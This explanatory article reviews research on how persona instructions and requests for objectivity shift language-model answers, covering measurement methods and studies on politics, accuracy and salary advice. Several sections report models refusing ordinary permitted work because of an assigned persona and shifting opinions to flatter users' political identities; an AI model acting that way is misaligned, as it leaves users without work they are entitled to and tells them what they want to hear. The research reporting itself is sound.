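# Persona instructions and requests for objectivity in language models

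## What is a persona instruction, and what does it mean to ask a model to be objective?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to other text, called a prompt. A persona instruction is a part of the prompt that tells the model who to be or whose view to take, such as a tax lawyer or a supporter of a political party. Companies use persona instructions to set a product's manner, and researchers use them to make one model stand in for many kinds of people. An objectivity instruction is a part of the prompt that tells the model to be objective, neutral, rigorous or impartial, or to ignore personal details that are irrelevant to the question.

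Many prompts contain both a persona instruction and a request for objectivity. A bank might tell a model to act as a "veteran equity analyst who believes in technology stocks" and add that its reports must be unbiased. Finding out how much the persona still influences the reports requires testing. How to test this depends on the kind of persona and on which of several meanings of "objective" is intended, and the test needs the right comparison.

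### How a prompt shapes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token after the tokens w₁ to wₙ. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a page-long answer.

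A persona instruction and an objectivity instruction enter this process as the question does, as more tokens to the right of the bar. The formula does not treat "be objective" as a rule that governs the other tokens. "You are a landlord" and "be objective" make different continuations more likely, and how their effects combine depends on what the model learned in training. The draw-and-append procedure can also magnify a small shift. If a persona raises the chance that an answer opens with "Yes" from 50% to 60%, the whole essay takes a different side in roughly one run out of ten, because every later sentence continues from that "Yes".

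*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. Because those documents are full of people, the model needs some grasp of how different people talk. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, it has to capture how Obama speaks. In post-training, the developer formats text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many the model can already play, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If it is even roughly right, a model still plays the Assistant when its prompt doesn't specify a persona.

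Chat products divide the prompt into messages. An early edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a public description of how the company's models should behave, defined a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: platform, developer, user, assistant or tool. (OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.) The operator, the company or person who deploys a model, usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message and that the user normally does not see.

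Operators tend to put personas in the system prompt. They can put objectivity instructions there too, or the user can type one later. A system prompt can also work against objectivity. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* includes a commitment never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment does not cover system prompts written by other operators.

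### Whose persona it is

Take one question, whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, and one description, a landlord. They can go together in three ways:

- An assigned persona, which the model itself is to adopt: "You are a landlord. Does rent control reduce the supply of housing?"
- A user persona, which describes the person asking: "I am a landlord. Does rent control reduce the supply of housing?"
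- A simulated user, whose choices the model is to predict or act out: "Marta is a landlord. A pollster asks her whether rent control reduces the supply of housing. Does she answer yes or no?"

The prompts differ by a few words, but a good response treats the landlord differently in each. Marta's answer ought to depend on her being a landlord, and a simulation in which landlords and tenants all reply alike has failed. A landlord who asks on his own behalf may reasonably get more detail about leases, but he should get the same account of the economics as anyone else. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes this position on factual questions, arguing that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the factual content the same. When an operator assigns the model a landlord persona, the right response depends on why the operator wanted one. A novelist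 wants the landlord's opinions, while a property firm may want only the landlord's working knowledge, without the opinions.

The research literature has mostly used a coarser division. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. Simulated users don't fit either category very well. Another survey, *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), accommodates them better by defining a persona in simulation work as the entity whose viewpoints and behaviour the researcher wants to reproduce.

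To study assigned personas, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, filled the template "You are a {persona}" with 162 descriptions, ranging from "engineer" to "Fidel Castro". They put this sentence in the system message, or at the top of the prompt if the model had no system message. To study user personas, Akpinar and colleagues placed a self-description before a factual question. Someone asking where the physician Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine might introduce themselves as a trainee chronobiologist, or as an aspiring shipbroker, whose field has no evident connection to the question.

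In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study simulated users. They described a user's appetite for risk to a model, then had it choose a phone case for that user in either vivid tangerine or muted pewter.

Models do not always distinguish between these cases. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 questions that a model answered correctly either with no persona or with a user persona unrelated to the question, but not both. In 35 of them, the model took on the user's identity. One prompt described the user as an orthodontist and asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe. The model had correctly named the Danube when no persona was present, but now replied that, as an orthodontist, its own knowledge was of dentistry. This was rare, but it means that in a test of user personas, a model can sometimes adopt the persona as if it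 had been assigned.

### What "objective" can mean

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how to define objectivity. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity*, Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger treat faithfulness to the facts, the absence of value commitments and freedom from personal bias as separate conceptions, each with its own difficulties. Similar distinctions matter for language models. An answer can be correct. It can be impartial, meaning it holds the sides of a dispute to the same standard and gives each a fair hearing. It can also be invariant, meaning it stays the same whoever is speaking or asking.

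Invariance is the least familiar of these and the easiest to test, since it needs no answer key. The tester changes only the persona and checks whether the answer changes. Invariance is also a weaker demand than it may sound. In Reiss and Sprenger's example, the figure of 324 metres for the Eiffel Tower's height depends on conventions about units and instruments, so it is not a view from nowhere, but it does not depend on who does the measuring.

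A model can become more correct and less invariant at the same time. Akpinar and colleagues put biomedical research questions to Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, with an objectivity instruction in the prompt. It answered 40% correctly when the prompt contained no persona, 48% when the user persona matched the topic, and 18% when the persona was unrelated to it. The matching persona improved correctness, but the difference is a fault by the standard of invariance, because the facts of medicine do not vary with the profession of the person asking.

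A model can easily be invariant without being correct, for example by repeating the same popular error to everyone. Impartiality does not guarantee correctness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, drawing on Max Weber, notes that a position gains no evidential support merely from lying between two others. A model that takes the middle position on a settled question is therefore impartial but wrong. Assigned personas probably more often lead to the reverse failure, in which the model is accurate but partial. A landlord persona, for example, can list five true facts about rent control that all favour landlords.

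Neutrality depends on whether the odds of picking the tangerine case change when the user's appetite for risk changes. Ren and colleagues state explicitly that a user with no colour preference need not pick that case half the time.

An operator who writes "be objective" has not chosen among these meanings, so the model's interpretation depends on its training. Akpinar and colleagues tested an instruction that begins "You are an objective question-answering assistant" and then asks for accurate, clear and concise responses. This is a request for correctness. It does not mention the person asking, although the researchers wanted the model to focus on the question rather than the persona. It also starts with "You are", as persona instructions do. An objectivity instruction worded this way adds a second character to the prompt, and the model has to produce text that fits both.

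### The comparison the question needs

Suppose an operator wants an AI analyst to examine a dataset on a job-training scheme and report whether the data support the claim that the scheme raises wages. Testing the effect of an objectivity instruction requires two opposed personas, such as an economist convinced that such schemes work and another convinced that they do not. The model answers the same question about the same data many times as each persona, first without the instruction and then with it, and nothing else in the prompt changes. A baseline with no persona, also run with and without the instruction, brings the total to six conditions.

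The baseline shows whether both personas shift the answers or only one does, and whether the objectivity instruction shifts them when there is no persona to counteract. The baseline answers are not necessarily correct, because the default assistant may have leanings of its own.

A careful comparison also controls for wording, since any change of wording can slightly alter a model's output. Luz de Araujo and Roth did this by running 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". If the outputs from two personas differ no more than the outputs from two of those paraphrases, the difference is probably due to wording.

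Researchers have run similar tests. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), for instance, AI agents with opposed prior beliefs analysed the same data. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the share of runs that end in "supported". *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports this share by persona for real analyses.

| Invented example | Without objectivity instruction | With objectivity instruction |
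|---|---|---|
| Persona convinced the scheme works | 80% | 70% |
| Persona convinced it does not | 30% | 40% |
| No persona | 60% | 60% |
| Persona gap | 50 points | 30 points |

The persona gap is the difference in output between the two opposed personas on the same task. Here the instruction to be objective reduces it from 50 points to 30. The residual persona effect is the gap with the instruction divided by the gap without it, so 30 / 50 = 0.6, and 60% of the persona's influence remains. A residual of 0 would mean that the instruction had removed the gap, 1 that it had left the gap unchanged, and anything above 1 that it had widened the gap. The baseline row also shows that the doubting persona has the larger effect, moving the answers 30 points from the no-persona figure, compared with 20 for the believing persona.

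Subtraction is enough when there are two possible answers. For longer lists of answers the usual measure is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over every possible answer x. If one persona chooses "supported" with probability p and the other with probability q, the terms for the two answers are |p − q| and |(1 − p) − (1 − q)|. These are equal, so half their sum is |p − q|. With two options, total variation distance is therefore the absolute difference between the personas' probabilities of choosing "supported", which in the example is 0.5 before the instruction and 0.3 after it.

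With a third possible answer, "inconclusive", one persona's runs might split 50/30/20 among the three answers and the other's 20/30/50. The distance is then ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of one persona's runs would have to give a different answer for its split to match the other's.

Ren and colleagues use this measure on two-option choices and count a choice as sensitive to the persona when the distance exceeds 0.15. They compute the distance separately for each order of the options, then average the results. Averaging the probabilities first could hide real shifts. If a persona made the model 20 points more likely to choose tangerine when it was listed first and 20 points less likely when it was listed second, the difference between the averaged probabilities would be zero.

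The residual persona effect is a ratio, so when the original gap is small, a trivial change produces a large percentage. Ren and colleagues guard against the same problem in a ratio of their own by excluding cases where the baseline effect is below 0.10. Sampling error can also be large. With 100 runs in each condition of the invented example, the 95% range around the 0.6 is about 0.3 to about 0.9, so the result hardly distinguishes an instruction that removes most of the persona's influence from one that removes very little.

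A low residual can also arise for bad reasons. It measures only invariance, so if both economists reported "supported" in 95% of runs on data that support nothing, the residual would be zero and the reports would be wrong. The residual might also be low because the model has stopped responding to the persona altogether, including the parts the operator wanted. Ren and colleagues check for this second problem by pairing each choice that should stay fixed with another that should change. The simulated user who picks a phone case also picks between a sales region with variable results and one with stable results. Changing the user's appetite for risk should affect the choice of region but not the choice of phone case, once the prompt has specified the user's colour preference or lack of one.

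## How far does an assigned persona move a model's answers?

How much a persona changes a model's answers depends heavily on the task. On political questionnaires, a one-paragraph persona can move a model's answers from one side of the scale to the other. On difficult science questions with a single right answer, an expert persona usually changes the score very little. The experiments below did not include an instruction to be objective, so their results show the effect of the persona alone.

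### Political questionnaires

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models with the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements on matters such as market regulation, civil liberties and religion. The test scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The models answered as 200,000 synthetic characters, one at a time, choosing between strongly agree, agree, disagree and strongly disagree. The researchers then repeated the test twice, adding "left leaning libertarian" before each character's description in one run and "right leaning authoritarian" in the other.

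The table gives the average movement each label caused in four of the models, with the economic axis first and the social axis second. Positive numbers mean movement to the right or towards authority. The persona gap is the right-authoritarian movement minus the left-libertarian movement. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label | Left-libertarian label | Persona gap |
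|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 / +1.36 | +2.83 / −0.40 | −1.24 / 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 / +6.88 | −1.77 / −2.35 | 7.32 / 9.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 / +3.71 | −0.74 / −0.95 | 5.26 / 4.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 / +7.18 | −1.02 / −1.90 | 5.69 / 9.08 |

In both large models, the gap on the social axis is about 9 points, nearly half the length of the scale. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to political cues. The results on the social axis clearly support this, but on the economic axis Llama's gap hardly grew. The study included only two families with both a small and a large model, so the claim about size is based on few comparisons.

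The left-libertarian label moved Qwen2.5-7B to the right on economics, and further than the label containing "right" did. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B also moved right under the left-libertarian label. The researchers suggest that small models lack the capacity to express economic nuance. Another possibility is that "libertarian" is often associated with support for free markets in American English. Either way, the ability to play the role correctly is probably part of what grows with model size.

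A persona can also shift a model's political answers without mentioning politics. Among the personas with no political label, those with business backgrounds tended to give answers further to the right on economics and those connected with history further to the left, and the pattern was stronger in the larger models. Assigning a model a role in finance may therefore also influence the economic opinions it expresses.

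### The disagreement over system prompts

Two studies seem to contradict each other about whether a persona in the system prompt has much effect. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found system prompts "largely ineffective" at shifting political answers, while user prompts did shift them. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, attribute 88% of the variance in economic scores to the persona in the system prompt, and 93% on a "society" axis that runs from progress to tradition. They attribute less than 3% to the choice of model.

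| | Bianchi and colleagues | Bućan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in the system prompt | One sentence asking for a "left" or "right" position; a second version added stances on nine topics | 70 to 250 words addressed to "you", at three levels of intensity |
| Models given these prompts | Eight compressed open models of up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max |
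| Questions | 200 yes-or-no questions on economic and personal freedom | 70 statements with five levels of agreement |
| Measure | "Yes" answers under the left persona minus "yes" answers under the right persona | Distance from the no-persona baseline, and share of variance |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from their choice of models. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, system prompts markedly changed the answers of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 model, but not those of most other models, including GPT-4.1. The two studies therefore agree about the GPT-5 family, the only case where their models are closely related.

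The length of the persona may matter too, but the evidence for that is weaker. When Bianchi and colleagues lengthened their personas with stances on nine topics, from gun control to healthcare, the results stayed about the same. Length alone does little. When Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek v3.1 a 228-word persona with no ideological content, the model moved 4 points from its baseline on 100-point scales, compared with an average of 38 for the four most extreme political personas. Neither team tried the other's personas on its own models, which would help to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

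A count of "yes" answers can also hide a persona's effect on a model's answers. A left-wing persona is more likely to say yes to legal abortion, and a right-wing persona is more likely to say yes to owning a gun. Both count as personal freedom, so the differences cancel out in the total.

In the "user prompts" that worked, Bianchi and colleagues replaced the persona with four political questions that already had answers, all from the left or all from the right, and let the model continue the pattern. The finding therefore doesn't show where to put a persona. The experiment compares telling a model its politics with showing it examples, and it changes the placement at the same time.

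Answered examples did not always move a model more than labels did. In a later experiment with nine answered examples per prompt, Llama-3.3-70B hardly moved in English. The same model had moved 5.2 points on economics and 6.9 on social questions when Bernardelle and colleagues labelled its characters right-wing and authoritarian. When the researchers in the later experiment reversed the test questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in the opposite direction to the one expected. The examples could have changed how readily the models answered yes, with little effect on their politics. The researchers themselves suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires.

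### What a share of variance means

The figures of 88% and 93% sound as if almost nothing but the persona matters. They are shares of variance, which statisticians write as η²:

η² = (variance between the persona averages) / (total variance)

The share of score variance that persona explains (η²) depends on how different the researcher's chosen personas are, even if scores vary equally within each persona. Suppose, for illustration, that scores under any one persona have a standard deviation of 3 points, and so a variance of 9. If two personas have averages 20 points apart, the between-persona variance is 10² = 100, and η² is 100 / (100 + 9), or 92%. If the averages are 2 points apart, η² is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

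Bućan and colleagues chose personas that span the political spectrum, from moderate to hardline, and acknowledge that this design partly explains the high share for persona. They argue that the low share for model identity is a real finding, because a model that resisted its persona would have raised it. That is partly right, but the shares have to add up to 100%, so spreading the personas further apart also shrinks the share left for everything else, including model identity. In an audit they cite, Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, and model identity explained more than 90% of the variance.

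Across the twelve personas, the models moved an average of between 24 points (DeepSeek v3.1) and 33 points (Kimi K2) from their baselines. Some of that movement came from models taking sides where they had previously declined to. With no persona, 38% of answers were neutral, compared with only 2% under the most extreme left-wing economic persona. Stronger wording did not always move the models further. Five of the seven scored less far left on economics under the "radical" left-wing persona than under the version one step milder.

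*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that a single pass through the Political Compass Test gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position. The economic axis depends on only 18 questions. In most models, the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format each add further variation. Bućan and colleagues reduce random variation by running every condition ten times, and Bernardelle and colleagues by averaging over very many characters. Neither method removes the effect of phrasing, since both teams kept the questions in one fixed wording.

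### Do models lean more readily towards authority?

In tests by Bernardelle and colleagues, the right-authoritarian label generally moved models several times as far as the left-libertarian one. This could be because most models already sit on the left-libertarian side without a persona, so they had more room to move the other way. Bernardelle and colleagues favour this explanation and describe it as a ceiling. Another possible explanation is that models take on right-wing personas more readily.

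Bućan and colleagues measured both how far each model moved and how close it came to the extreme that the persona described, which lets us test the ceiling explanation. Hardline right-wing economic personas moved models 52 points on average, and radical left-wing ones moved them 38. But models with left-wing personas ended up closer to their target, 8 points away compared with 11 for those with right-wing personas. The economic results therefore fit the ceiling explanation well.

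On the axis from authority (0) to liberty (100), the personas moved models further towards authority than towards liberty, even after allowing for where the models started. The average model started at about 56. The hardline authoritarian persona moved it down 50 points, or 89% of the available distance, while the radical libertarian persona moved it up 29 points, or 67% of the 44 available. The difference may come from the models themselves, or the libertarian persona may have been worded less extremely.

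The same researchers found that personas affect a model's answers even on topics the personas don't mention. In a follow-up test, four personas specified positions on economics and government but not on progress or tradition. Each model's society scores still differed by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, and the authoritarian, pro-market persona moved every model into the traditional half of the scale. Models seem to fill in the rest of a persona's politics from the positions it specifies.

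### Opinions in free text

Questionnaires may exaggerate the effect of a persona because they reduce an ambivalent view to a single choice. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 13 models to write opinions of up to 200 words on 450 invented news items, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. Three models, two of which were also being tested, scored the responses from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

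The researchers also assigned five of the models a persona from the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters: the "Outsider Left", the centrist "Stressed Sideliners" or the "Faith and Flag Conservatives". They separately varied whether the prompt described the user's political type and whether the user expressed an opinion, which let them compare assigned and user personas in one experiment.

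The assigned persona explained 24.9% of the variance in stance for DeepSeek-V3.1, and about 21% for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For o4-mini it explained 11.2%, less than the user persona's 14.5%. These shares are far below 90%, but the two studies calculated variance over different units. Fu and colleagues scored each response separately, so the total variance included differences between news items, which made up most of the 58% to 66% that no factor explained. In the figures from Bućan and colleagues, persona, model and their interaction together account for about 99% of the variance. This suggests that each data point was the score for a whole questionnaire, which averages out differences between questions. The free-text personas were also voter profiles, which were milder than "hardline" manifestos.

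Fu and colleagues found that assigning a persona did not make a model harder for users to sway. Whether the model had a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's identity or opinion moved its answers. In an invented example, a model that moves from −1 to −4 for a left-wing user might, when given a conservative persona, move from +4 to +1 for the same user. The persona changes the starting point, but the user still shifts the answer by about the same amount. An operator who assigns a centrist persona to keep a model from flattering its users should therefore not expect much protection. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain than the pattern, since the judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 responses.

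### Questions with a right answer

Developers' guides often recommend telling a model that it is an expert. *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), tested this advice on six models from OpenAI and Google, all now superseded. It used 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered every question 25 times under each persona.

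On the science questions, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline in any model, and matching the expert to the subject didn't help. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. An engineering expert persona, for example, raised its score by about 9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

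Personas that implied ignorance had a clearer effect. A layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" and a toddler who believes that the moon is made of cheese all lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions. This difference makes sense because a persona instruction contains no physics and so cannot add knowledge the model lacks, but it can make a wrong answer fit the character better. Whether the lower accuracy counts as a failure depends on the operator's purpose, since an operator who wants a realistic toddler would not want correct answers about quantum mechanics.

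A persona can also stop a model from answering. When it was given the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in 10.6 of 25 attempts per question on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar reply, in which a model answered a geography question as if it were an orthodontist.

A persona can change a model's answers even when the average score stays flat. Basil and colleagues found that personas could dramatically raise or lower performance on individual questions, but that these changes largely cancelled out. Such a model fails the standard of invariance despite its steady total score.

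Other studies find that the effects on accuracy and style vary with the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that models given expert personas scored lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) used 38 expert roles and 1,140 open-ended questions, and found small overall differences in quality but large changes in how the answers were written. Expert roles did best on requests for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts often did better on conceptual questions that call for a concise explanation.

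Personas moved older models' answers more. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a gap of 39 percentage points between the best and worst of their 162 personas when GPT-3.5 answered TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The lowest-scoring persona was a person with a fascist ideology. The tempting wrong answers on this test are beliefs that some people hold, so a persona's outlook matters more than it would on a chemistry test. Averaged over three tests, the gap was 21 points for GPT-3.5 and under 5 for GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that personas based on demographic groups can also lower scores on reasoning tasks.

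### From test scores to salary advice

A model's test scores can stay stable across personas even when its answers on other tasks differ widely. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on three tasks of increasing practical importance.

The models first answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU under personas such as "You are a female" or "You are a migrant". Of 720 comparisons between personas, 5 showed a significant difference, and 2 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

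The models then graded answers to the same questions, with the prompt describing the person who had given the answer. There were more significant differences between men and women in this task, and in all of them the models were more likely to accept an answer from a woman, including when it was wrong.

Finally, the models advised a job applicant in Denver on what salary to ask for. The recommended salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between personas (28%). The models often recommended substantially lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates. The researchers combined the traits with the highest average salaries into one persona, a "male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, a "female Hispanic refugee". The recommended salary was significantly higher for the expatriate in 35 of 40 cases.

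The researchers conclude that economic advice is a more revealing test of bias than knowledge questions. That may well be true, but their design changed both the task and the type of persona. The multiple-choice test assigned a persona to the model ("You are"), while the grading and salary tests gave one to the user ("I am"). The salary result shows that a model treats users differently, but not what salary advice it would give if an operator told it to be a refugee. A salary question also has no answer key to constrain the response, and in that respect it is closer to the political questions than to MMLU.

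### Is it the persona or the wording?

Luz de Araujo and Roth compared their 162 personas with the 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to see how much of a persona's effect is due to wording alone. In all seven models and on every dataset, results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, whose results mostly stayed close to the no-persona baseline. Personas therefore have effects beyond those of rewording.

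The same control shows that a statistically significant difference is not enough to establish a persona effect. Across seven models and seven attitudes, such as altruism and traditionalism, the choice of persona made a significant difference in 44 of the 49 combinations. The choice between paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" did so in 35. A study without this control could easily have reported those 35 as persona effects. Near-synonymous personas can also produce very different results. Gemma-7B refused 29% of requests as a "black person" and 3% as an "african-american person".

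Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a related test of user personas on seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. A model can learn that a user is a woman because she says so, from her name, or from how she wrote earlier in the conversation. The researchers compared six such cues on eight tasks, including medical questions, salary advice and judgements of personal disputes from Reddit, and looked for differences by age, gender and ethnicity.

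A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in 1 of the 24, and an explicit statement in the user's message produced them in 20. Real conversation histories, probably the most natural of the cues, produced them in 9, and another cue led to exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9. The direction of the differences sometimes depended on the cue too. On the Reddit disputes, conversation histories frequently lowered accuracy for White personas and raised it for Black ones, while explicit statements did the reverse. Some of the significant differences will be small, because the study included more than ten million responses. Even so, a researcher who had tried only one cue could have concluded that there was no bias or that it was nearly everywhere, depending on the cue.

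This matters for the salary study, which used an explicit statement in the user's message. In Weeber and colleagues' salary questions, older users received recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that an assistant with a memory will already have such facts about its users stored. Neither study tested whether a remembered fact acts like an explicit statement or like a hint in the conversation history.

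The closest evidence on personas that the model itself is to adopt comes from *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026). They measured how much one attribute of a persona, such as high or low risk tolerance, changed the odds of one answer over another. They tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Post-training strengthened most persona effects, but unevenly. In OLMo-3, for example, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of task.

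Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of strengthening and weakening in one pair could predict the pattern in another. In 40 of 42 attempts, it predicted worse than assuming that post-training had multiplied every effect by the same number, and in 29 of those it was significantly worse. A more flexible method did no worse than that assumption, but hardly any better.

Even within a single model, effects measured under one prompt wording predicted the effects under another less well than new measurements did. This was true of all six models tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often didn't make the predictions worse. Updating the estimates with 64 questions per attribute under the new prompt typically gave better predictions than reusing the old estimates, but the researchers detected no advantage from starting with the old measurements.

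## Does telling the model to be objective remove the effect?

A corrective instruction, such as telling the model to be objective, can remove nearly all of a persona's effect or almost none of it, depending on the model, the persona and the wording. Some wordings make the effect larger. The evidence is thin because most of the experiments below measured accuracy on questions with a right answer, several used models that are now old, and only one used the word "objective".

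### Asking for no stereotypes

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, assigned models 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics. The models then took 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning, in subjects from college physics to law and programming. Although none of the personas gave a model a good reason to do worse, 80% of them lowered ChatGPT-3.5's scores on at least one test. For GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers found bias in 5 of the 12 personas they tried (42%). The second percentage is based on differences in a persona's overall score rather than drops on single tests, so the two are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4-Turbo's losses were clearly smaller.

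Many of the errors were refusals. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability, but when given the persona of a physically disabled person, it often replied that it could not do the calculation because of the disability. Such refusals made up 58% of the errors under that persona. Personas also lowered accuracy on questions the model tried to answer.

The researchers then tested whether an extra sentence would help. In their basic prompt, they told ChatGPT-3.5 to take a role and said it was critical to answer while "staying true to the characteristics and attributes of this role". They added various corrections to this prompt and compared two pairs of personas on four subjects each. The table shows the gap in each pair as a relative drop, averaged over the four subjects. A drop of 44% means that if the able-bodied persona scored 60%, the disabled persona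 scored about 34%.

| Change to the prompt | Drop from able-bodied to disabled persona | Drop from atheist to religious persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| "Don't refuse to answer the question" | 48% | 51% |
| "Make sure that you don't make any stereotypical assumptions about this role" | 35% | 40% |
| "Treat this role's competencies on par with those of any human" | 25% | 59% |
| Make every effort to answer, "while staying within the scope of this role" | 39% | 83% |
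| Persona described as "an expert in the subject" | 50% | 20% |
| Persona given a matching profession, such as "a physically-disabled historian" | 6% | 1% |

The instruction against stereotypes left nearly 80% of the gap in both pairs. The instruction to treat the role as equally competent almost halved the disability gap but slightly widened the religious one. Gupta and colleagues call these general instructions ineffective. That is fair as practical advice, since an operator could not have known in advance which wording would help which persona, but it slightly understates the results for disability.

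The results for individual tests vary a lot around the averages. With the instruction against stereotypes, the disability gap in college mathematics fell from 38% to 6%, while the gap in world history fell only from 71% to 64%. The mathematics test has only 99 questions, so part of the difference between the two subjects is probably noise.

The basic prompt may also have made correction unusually hard. It described staying true to the role's attributes as critical, while the corrections required the model to disregard some of what it associated with those attributes. The wording that did the most harm to the religious persona repeated the instruction to stay in the role. Gupta and colleagues did not test the corrections with a milder persona instruction, which might have made them more effective.

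Adding a profession closed most of the gap, but it did so by changing the persona. A historian is expected to answer history questions well, so the right answer no longer conflicts with the role. The operator has to know the subject in advance to pick a matching profession. Adding the more general "an expert in the subject" instead helped the religious persona and slightly hurt the disabled one.

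Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy under demographic personas. Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost no significant differences on multiple-choice questions. But models can still refuse a task because it doesn't suit their character. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave two models detailed biographies that contained no instructions about how to program. With a research librarian's biography, one model hedged and refused to write code, but the other did not. The researchers noticed this pattern only after running the experiment, so it needs to be replicated. Nobody seems to have rerun the 2023 corrections on a current model, so it is unclear whether they would work better now.

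### Facts first, whoever is asking

The most encouraging results come from tests with user personas. Akpinar and colleagues ran Claude models with and without an instruction to be "an objective question-answering assistant", and measured how much adding a persona changed accuracy. A smaller change in either direction means a more robust model.

| Model and test | User persona | Change without the instruction | Change with it | Share remaining |
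|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Unrelated to the question | 89% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Unrelated to the question | 22% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doctoral-level science (GPQA) | Matches the question | 4.5% | 1.2% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, statements about tables (TabFact) | Matches the question | 1.6% | 0.5% | 31% |

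The second row shows the best result for an objectivity instruction in any of these experiments. An irrelevant self-description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by more than a fifth without the instruction, but had almost no effect with it. The older Claude 3 Sonnet still lost more than half of its correct answers when given the same instruction.

The figures for GPQA and TabFact are relative changes, and they are less impressive than they look. On GPQA, which had 439 questions, a 1.2% change means 3 more wrong answers. If the model was about equally accurate without the instruction, a 4.5% change means roughly 11. The difference between 11 questions and 3 could easily be chance.

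The instruction helped, so Akpinar and colleagues kept it for the rest of their experiments, which covered six models. Even with it, a persona unrelated to the topic significantly lowered accuracy on biomedical research questions in all six models, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

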